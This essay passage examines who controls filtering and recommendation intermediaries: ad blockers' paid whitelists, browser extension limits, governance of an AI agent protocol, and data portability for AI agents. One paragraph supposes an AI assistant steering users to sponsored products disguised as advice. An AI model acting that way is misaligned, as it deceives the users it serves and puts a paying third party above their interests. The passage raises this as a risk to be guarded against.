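Someone still has to pay for building and maintaining the filters. In 2011, the company behind Adblock Plus began letting through adverts that met its standards for being unobtrusive, and charged larger advertisers for a place on the approved list. German courts upheld the practice. People who had installed software to block adverts were now using a product that advertisers paid for. Commercial blockers now generally operate within the scheme, although uBlock Origin rejected it and still works without one.

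An AI assistant could face the same temptation, with less chance of anyone noticing. A feed can show adverts beside other posts, whereas an assistant may suggest only one or two products. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that paid influence is harder to recognise when it is presented as advice. They want assistants to disclose sponsorship and never let it override a limit the user has set. Subscriptions would avoid the conflict of interest, but only people who could afford the fee would have a filter that works for them.

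### A new gatekeeper

Outside rankers need someone's permission to operate. In 2019, Google announced new rules for extensions to its Chrome browser. The rules still allowed ad blockers but limited how they could intercept material and how many filtering rules they could use at once. Google cited security and speed, and developers disagree about how much blocking power was lost. Firefox kept the older system, so people who wanted full blocking could still get it by switching browsers. An extension that reorders a social feed is just as dependent on the browser, and it can't change the feed in the platform's phone app.

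The equivalent rules for AI agents are still being developed. Many agents connect to outside data and tools through the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard that Anthropic released in late 2024 and later donated to an industry foundation. According to Gamba and colleagues, platform providers make up the foundation's governing board, and organisations representing users have no formal standing. Gamba and colleagues think decisions about the standard can still be challenged, because it is young and companies have not yet built everything around it.

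Wang and colleagues reply that users can switch between AI providers or run an open model at home. This would protect a user from a bad provider but not from a platform that shuts out every agent. Their YouTube test worked because YouTube lets outside software search its videos. The legal right to a copy of a user's data doesn't include a right to have an agent rearrange her feed. Her agent may also have spent years learning what she wants, and she loses that knowledge when she switches unless she can take it with her. Liu, Wang and colleagues warn that even a portable profile gives her little control unless she can also limit what each service does with it and withdraw her permission.

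Gamba and colleagues found that spam filtering gave people much better email inboxes, but the organised means of challenging how the filters worked collapsed. If the same happened with recommendation agents, a user might be delighted with the recommendations but have nobody to complain to when the agent stopped showing something they wanted.
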